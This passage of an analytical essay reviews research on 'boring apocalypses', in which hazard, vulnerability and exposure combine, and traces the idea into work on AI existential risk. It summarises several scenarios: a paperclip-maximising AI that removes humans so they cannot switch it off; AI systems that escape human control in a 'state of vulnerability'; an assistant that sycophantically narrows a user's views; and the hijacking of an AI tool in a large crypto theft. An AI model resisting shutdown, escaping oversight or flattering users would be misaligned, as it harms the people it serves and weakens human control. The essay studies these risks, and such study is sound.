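The definition still covers a boring apocalypse, because a long decline must also pass a point of no return at some stage, or it is only a very bad period of history. Ord can add that a risk factor matters only because it makes passing that point more likely, so asking about the decisive moment leaves nothing out. In practice, though, that moment may be recognisable only in hindsight, and a path made up of forty minor failures has no obvious place in a list of causes. It could go under "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", to which Ord also gives a chance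 of about 1 in 30, but nobody could tell from that entry what to fix.

Estimates of volcanic risk show how a list of causes can hide the role of vulnerability and exposure. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for volcanic eruptions with another study's estimate of up to 1 in 6 for an eruption that could threaten civilisation this century. They suggest that Ord's figure may be too low, but it is the chance that an eruption destroys humanity's potential, while the other figure is the chance that an eruption occurs. If both were right and covered the same eruptions, which they probably don't, about 1 eruption in 1,700 would be an existential catastrophe. That ratio depends on how vulnerable and exposed society is, so it could change even if volcanic activity stayed the same.

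Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, raises another objection to Ord's definition. Ord defines humanity's potential as the set of all futures still open to it. Baum argues that an event which left even an infinitesimal chance of fulfilling that potential would then not count as an existential catastrophe, and calls this "unreasonably extreme". Baum reads Ord rather literally here, since most people would say that a nearly hopeless prospect had been destroyed. But Baum's example shows the definition's practical effect. Ord doubts that heat stress could be an existential risk even at 20°C of warming, because some coastal and high-altitude areas would remain habitable. This reasoning doesn't address whether the people crowded into those areas could keep a civilisation going.

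Baum also argues that uncertainty makes a risk more likely to count as a global catastrophic one. When nobody knows how severe an event would be, the wide range of possible severities is more likely to extend past the threshold for a global catastrophe. According to Baum, much of the uncertainty about climate change comes from complex interactions under moderate warming, the kind of path that interests Liu and colleagues. The argument gives them a good reason to investigate mundane failures, but no reason to think that such failures have a high probability of ending in catastrophe. Baum accepts that some probabilities are too small to matter for policy.

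### False security and harmful cures

Liu and colleagues think neglecting vulnerability could be worse than a missed opportunity. Governments may adopt a simple technical fix, such as more vaccine production capacity, as a symbolic action and put off harder reforms. The public would then feel safe while society remained fragile. They write that defeating a global pandemic or securing humanity against nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if social strife or ecosystem collapse followed decades later.

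"Hollow" seems too strong. Preventing a nuclear war would save an enormous number of lives and gain decades to deal with the next problem. *Extinction of the human species* adds that a civilisation that avoids such catastrophes will have more resources and be better able to coordinate when it faces a threat of extinction. False security is a danger only if work on hazards displaces work on vulnerabilities, and Liu and colleagues give no case in which it has. They say that technical solutions may be indispensable against some risks, so their objection is to relying on those solutions alone.

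The remedies that Liu and colleagues propose could also do harm, which they call "iatrogenesis", the medical term for harm caused by the healer. This applies to legal remedies too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that holding people culpable for creating catastrophic risks should make them more careful, but often also gives them a motive to hide the risks. Liu and colleagues also admit that their approach brings the ordinary defects of institutions into the study of existential risk and makes it harder to design a response. They leave open whether the gain is worth the added complexity.

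If small failures can cascade into a catastrophe, small improvements in governance might prevent one. This is the most hopeful idea in the paper, but it depends on how often small failures cascade that far, which is the same missing number. If they hardly ever do, good governance is still worth having, but mostly for other reasons.

### How other researchers have used the paper

The distinction between hazard and vulnerability has had more success than the taxonomies. Sundaram and Mani call the paper's framing influential and cite two works that use it. *Climate Endgame* adds response as a fourth term. A 2021 study of volcanoes led by Mani borrows the idea of existential vulnerabilities and identifies "pinch points" where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems cluster near volcanoes. An eruption there could have global effects without being a super-eruption. This is probably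 the most concrete development of the argument about small shocks, though global disruption is much less severe than irreversible collapse.

Later work has made less use of exposure. Sundaram and Mani's summary of the paper includes only two terms in the formula, hazard and vulnerability. They also describe a 2025 framework that treats global catastrophic risk as arising mostly within a single global system. It keeps hazards and vulnerabilities and adds amplification, the process by which a hazard grows into a much larger catastrophe, and latent risk, which exists now but becomes active only under future conditions, for instance after a collapse. Amplification covers the spread of a shock, for which Liu and colleagues' scheme has no separate term.

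Other works cite the paper more briefly. Baum lists it in a footnote on the theory of global catastrophic risk and doesn't use its categories. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, cite it among works that criticise the older approach of assessing one hazard at a time, and name *The Precipice* as one of the clearest descriptions of that approach. They searched a database for every document that mentions existential or global catastrophic risk, found 3,437, and sorted the relevant ones into ten clusters by the references they share. Some clusters still centre on single hazards, such as artificial intelligence, climate change and pandemics. Another covers global resilience and food security. It began in 2015, so research was already turning towards resilience before Liu, Lauta and Maas published.

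The paper's citation count is modest, given that the anthology's editors call its approach "now widely adopted". The University of Copenhagen's page for the article, archived in January 2025, shows 16 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" in the same database up to 2024. Scopus misses much of this field's work, which often appears in reports and online forums, and researchers can take an idea from disaster studies without citing the paper that introduced it to the field. So the editors may be right that the approach is widely adopted, even if few people have used this paper's version of it.

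Governments have changed their approach less than researchers have. According to Sundaram and Mani, governance of global catastrophic risks still tends to address one hazard or class of hazards at a time, and it is much less clear who is responsible for the vulnerabilities that could make those hazards catastrophic.

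## Artificial intelligence in the paper and in later work

Liu, Lauta and Maas use AI as their main example of what a field misses when it looks only at hazards. In 2018 most work on existential risk from AI was about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Researchers asked whether a machine could reach that level by repeatedly improving itself, how soon this might happen, and how to keep its goals in line with human ones. Liu and colleagues call this work "worthwhile and necessary", but argue that it covers only the most direct way AI could end humanity.

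### Three claims from 2018

Liu and colleagues first apply their distinction between sufficient and necessary causes. Superintelligence might be sufficient to cause an existential catastrophe, but it isn't necessary. They add, "cynically", that human-level intelligence already seems more than sufficient to pose an array of existential risks. People built nuclear weapons, for example, without AI.

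Liu, Lauta and Maas's example of surveillance is more original. Governments could combine automated hacking, geospatial sensing, data analysis and autonomous drones to find a rogue group before it released an engineered pathogen. A totalitarian government could use the same tools to find and crush its opponents. The tools could also destabilize nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having weapons that the other can't find and destroy. If AI exposed hidden weapons, a country that feared losing its own in a first strike would have a reason to use them early.

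"AI surveillance" fits badly into a list of hazards because the same system could make an engineered pandemic less likely but a lasting tyranny and a nuclear war more likely. Whether it would make humanity safer overall depends on the relative likelihood of these catastrophes, which Liu and colleagues don't try to estimate.

Their last claim is that harms nobody would call existential on their own, such as unemployment from automation, widespread cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda, might together make the public anxious about technology and distrustful of regulators. Governments might then rush through bad regulation or stop cooperating with one another, which would make it harder to deal with climate change and synthetic biology as well as AI. These harms are existential risk factors in Ord's sense.

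Liu and colleagues discuss this in only about a page and call the examples brief sketches. They don't explain, for instance, how job losses in one country would lead to a failed treaty on biological weapons.

### Existing AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) supply some of the missing steps. They cite Liu, Lauta and Maas for the view that catastrophes can arise from many mundane vulnerabilities, and for examples of how narrow AI could be enough to pose an existential risk. They say they want to contribute to this perspective. They apply Ord's term "risk factor" to AI that already existed or that companies were clearly about to build.

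They trace the effects of AI through power and information. AI can change the balance of power between states, between states and large companies, and between states and their citizens. It also affects what people believe and how well countries can attack or defend computer networks. One of their causal chains runs from social media to pandemics:

1. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they optimise the AI systems that choose posts to hold people's attention.
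2. These systems favour emotionally charged posts and show people more of what they already agree with.
3. The public becomes more polarised and false claims spread more easily, which governments and other groups exploit with deliberate disinformation.
4. People trust the authorities less, so when a pandemic arrives, fewer of them accept quarantine, masks or vaccines.
5. A disease that a cooperative public might have contained spreads further, and the risk of an existential catastrophe rises.

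The evidence gets weaker along the chain. For the early steps, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite studies of social media and the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used features of Facebook's feed to gather like-minded users into large groups and gradually make them more receptive to disinformation. The fourth step has some support from the Covid-19 pandemic, when conspiracy theories about vaccines spread on social media. Jehn and colleagues' finding that trust predicted how countries fared early in the pandemic also fits. The last step is mostly conjecture, because Covid-19 came nowhere near ending humanity, and people who refuse a mask against a disease that most patients survive might behave differently if it killed half of those infected.

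In the 2018 paper's terms, the pathogen is the hazard and distrust is a cultural vulnerability. AI adds to the vulnerability without changing the pathogen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe a path in which AI affects the hazard, by helping malicious people design a more dangerous pathogen. The two paths need different remedies, since better control of laboratory tools would not reduce distrust.

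Liu, Lauta and Maas combine their chains in a diagram and use it to compare the effects of AI. Tension between states affects five of their six sources of existential risk, because it could lead to an AI arms race or to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Surveillance of citizens affects only one, the risk of a stable repressive regime. They therefore suggest that relations between states deserve particular attention, but call such deductions "speculative at best". This caution is justified, because one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones. The paper also omits most of AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

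### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh turned a similar idea into an explicit hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025). The paper contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence. The standard illustration is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It removes humans because they might switch it off and because it can use their atoms. This fits Ord's view of an existential catastrophe as a decisive moment. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, though it may partly recover between them, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Many different AI systems contribute, each affecting only some parts of society at first.

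Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and they are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse permanently.

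The scenario's trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a major hazard even in a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show that a minor shock could be enough to cause collapse. It better illustrates how vulnerability multiplies a hazard, since the same blackout would do less damage where people trusted their government and one another. The last step, from widespread war to irreversible collapse, has the least detail.

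Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Like Liu and colleagues, she replies that the modern world is much more closely connected. Her example, Covid-19, is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the world can't recover from one.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage, because a complex account is more realistic and governments can learn from it what to monitor. She proposes centralised control for decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. These bodies would need to know when the accumulated damage was approaching a dangerous threshold, and she leaves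 setting the thresholds to later work.

She also admits that accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically than single events, and that researchers need new methods to calculate how small risks combine. Still, she sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This doesn't show that the two are equally likely. Comparing them would require some idea of how often accumulated harm becomes irreversible, which neither she nor Liu and colleagues provide.

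Kasirzadeh's argument closely resembles that of the 2018 paper. Both papers say that the field pays too much attention to sudden events, and both describe a fragile society that a further shock could bring down. But the January 2025 version of Kasirzadeh's paper doesn't cite *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. It does cite Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and it thanks Maas for feedback, so the earlier argument may have reached it indirectly. On this evidence, the two papers seem more likely to have reached similar views separately than through influence. Kasirzadeh takes her account of cascades and tipping points from systems analysis, which is much older than either paper.

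### How the idea changed in 2025 and 2026

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, divides AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from AI interacting with markets, governments and other parts of society, even when every system works as its designers intended. Grey and Segerie split these into decisive and accumulative risks, crediting Kasirzadeh and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2019 of going out with a bang or a whimper.

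However, Grey and Segerie distinguish decisive from accumulative failures differently than Kasirzadeh does. Their example of a decisive failure is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and US share prices plunged within minutes, before people intervened and restored stability. They note that the underlying vulnerability builds up before such an event. Kasirzadeh would call a slow build-up followed by a trigger accumulative, but for Grey and Segerie an accumulative failure needs no trigger. In their example, news organisations use AI to save money, platforms filter posts automatically and researchers write papers faster, all for sensible reasons, until checking whether something is true takes more effort than most people will make.

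Grey and Segerie also describe a different end state. They say in a footnote that a collapse from which civilisation never recovers is possible but extremely improbable. Their accumulative risks lead mostly to "gradual disempowerment", in which people survive but lose control over their institutions. If the loss were permanent, it could still count as existential under Bostrom's definition. Making this case requires showing why people could never regain control, but not how a cascade of small failures would destroy civilisation.

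In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give vulnerability a central role in a more sudden kind of disaster. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could obtain, everything it needs to escape human control. People might cause this by giving systems more access for profit or military advantage, or a system might acquire that access on its own. Disaster then needs only a catalyst, which they compare to a spark in a powder keg.

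Stix and colleagues write that the catalyst could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction. As an example of a pure malfunction, they describe an odd string of characters that made older GPT models explain the word "distribute" when a user asked what the string meant. That error was harmless, but a similar one in a system that runs a power grid might not be. They conclude that in a state of vulnerability "every deployment is a roll of the dice", because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction.

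The total risk depends on the chance of disaster each time, as it does with Liu and colleagues' small shocks, and Stix and colleagues decline to estimate that chance. Without an estimate, their argument is a weak basis for predicting disaster, though it is still a good reason to limit what AI systems can reach.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), by Li, Jiang and Huan Liu (not Hin-Yan Liu), gives the smallest and most measurable version of the idea. It describes a person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and acceptable, but over many conversations the assistant may learn which explanations the person likes and make others harder to consider. A safety test of single answers would not detect this. Because people now use the same assistant for work, shopping and personal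 problems, what it infers in one area could affect its advice in another.

Some of this can be tested by experiment. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three weeks of talking to a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social interactions. In a four-week trial of chatbots, the type of conversation researchers assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the use caused them. These findings are about the welfare of individual users, and the idea has become easier to test partly because this harm is much smaller than an existential catastrophe. Li and colleagues don't assume that accumulative harms are as severe as existential ones.

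Of these later works on AI, only Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's clearly builds on Liu, Lauta and Maas. Li and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh but not the 2018 paper. Stix and colleagues list 130 works that they reviewed, including the works by Kasirzadeh and by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen and a later literature review by Maas, but not the 2018 paper.

### Whether people would notice in time

A natural objection to all these accounts is that slow failures leave time to correct them. If AI were ruining public debate or putting too much power in too few hands, people would notice and governments would act. If those who benefited refused to give way, the dispute would end in open conflict. That conflict looks like a decisive event after all, since humanity's fate would depend on who won.

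Li and colleagues give three reasons why people might not notice gradual harm. It has no single moment that attracts attention. It is also hard to attribute, since a person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may be using it because of the isolation. And it is hard to measure, because researchers must decide what to track, for how long and against what baseline, and a group that is doing badly may not show up in an average.

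Noticing a danger may not be enough to stop it. Grey and Segerie retell the "production web" story, in which companies automate one department at a time. An automated manufacturer soon buys only from automated suppliers, because they send a quote in seconds while people take hours. Some executives see the danger, but a company that brings back human approval loses business to its competitors, and a country that requires it loses industry to its neighbours. By the time the pattern is obvious, automated systems run the electricity and food supply, and switching them off would cause an immediate collapse.

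The possibility of open conflict is less of a problem for the accumulative view than it seems, because Kasirzadeh's hypothesis already includes a triggering event, which could be a war. The earlier build-up would still matter because it would affect who had power when the conflict began and how much damage society could absorb.

The record so far is mixed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that in 2021 the Australian government proposed making Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, but the parties eventually reached an agreement. The government had noticed a problem and acted on it despite some disruption, so the objection still largely holds. The replies show how correction could fail, but an existential catastrophe would require it to fail almost everywhere and permanently.

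### The theft from Binance

A recent crime shows how the three terms apply to AI. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. They took the money within minutes, and ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) calls the theft the biggest crypto heist in history. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) puts the loss at more than $6.3 billion and reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group.

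Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The other steps needed no AI. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the attack.

The hacking group is the hazard. The vulnerabilities include an AI tool that outsiders could take over, people who could fall for a sham interview, and an engineer's laptop, which Radcliffe says Binance was investigating as compromised. The exposure is whatever the attackers could reach from there, and it was large because Binance held so much of other people's money.

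Sorting the case this way shows that AI was part of the vulnerability. Someone who thought of AI only as a hazard would look for a dangerous system or attackers using one, and might overlook a useful tool inside the victim's company. The terms also help distinguish the remedies. Law enforcement can address the hazard by pursuing the group, and an exchange can reduce its exposure by keeping less money within reach of any one system. Stix and colleagues' advice to give an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task would apply to the tool, though how much it would have helped depends on what the tool could do.

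The terms are less helpful for what happened next. Greig reports that the hackers spent days moving the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions, while the FBI urged other companies to block them. This is a matter of response and recovery, which Hendrycks and Mazeika's "ability to cope" describes better. It is also unclear whether the tool's access to other systems was a vulnerability or an exposure.

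The case isn't evidence about extinction. A company lost a great deal of money, and its failure didn't set off a global collapse. Radcliffe reports that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funds for North Korea's weapons programmes, so one could link the theft to existential risk. But such links are easy to make, and this one doesn't show whether the theft made nuclear war even slightly more likely.
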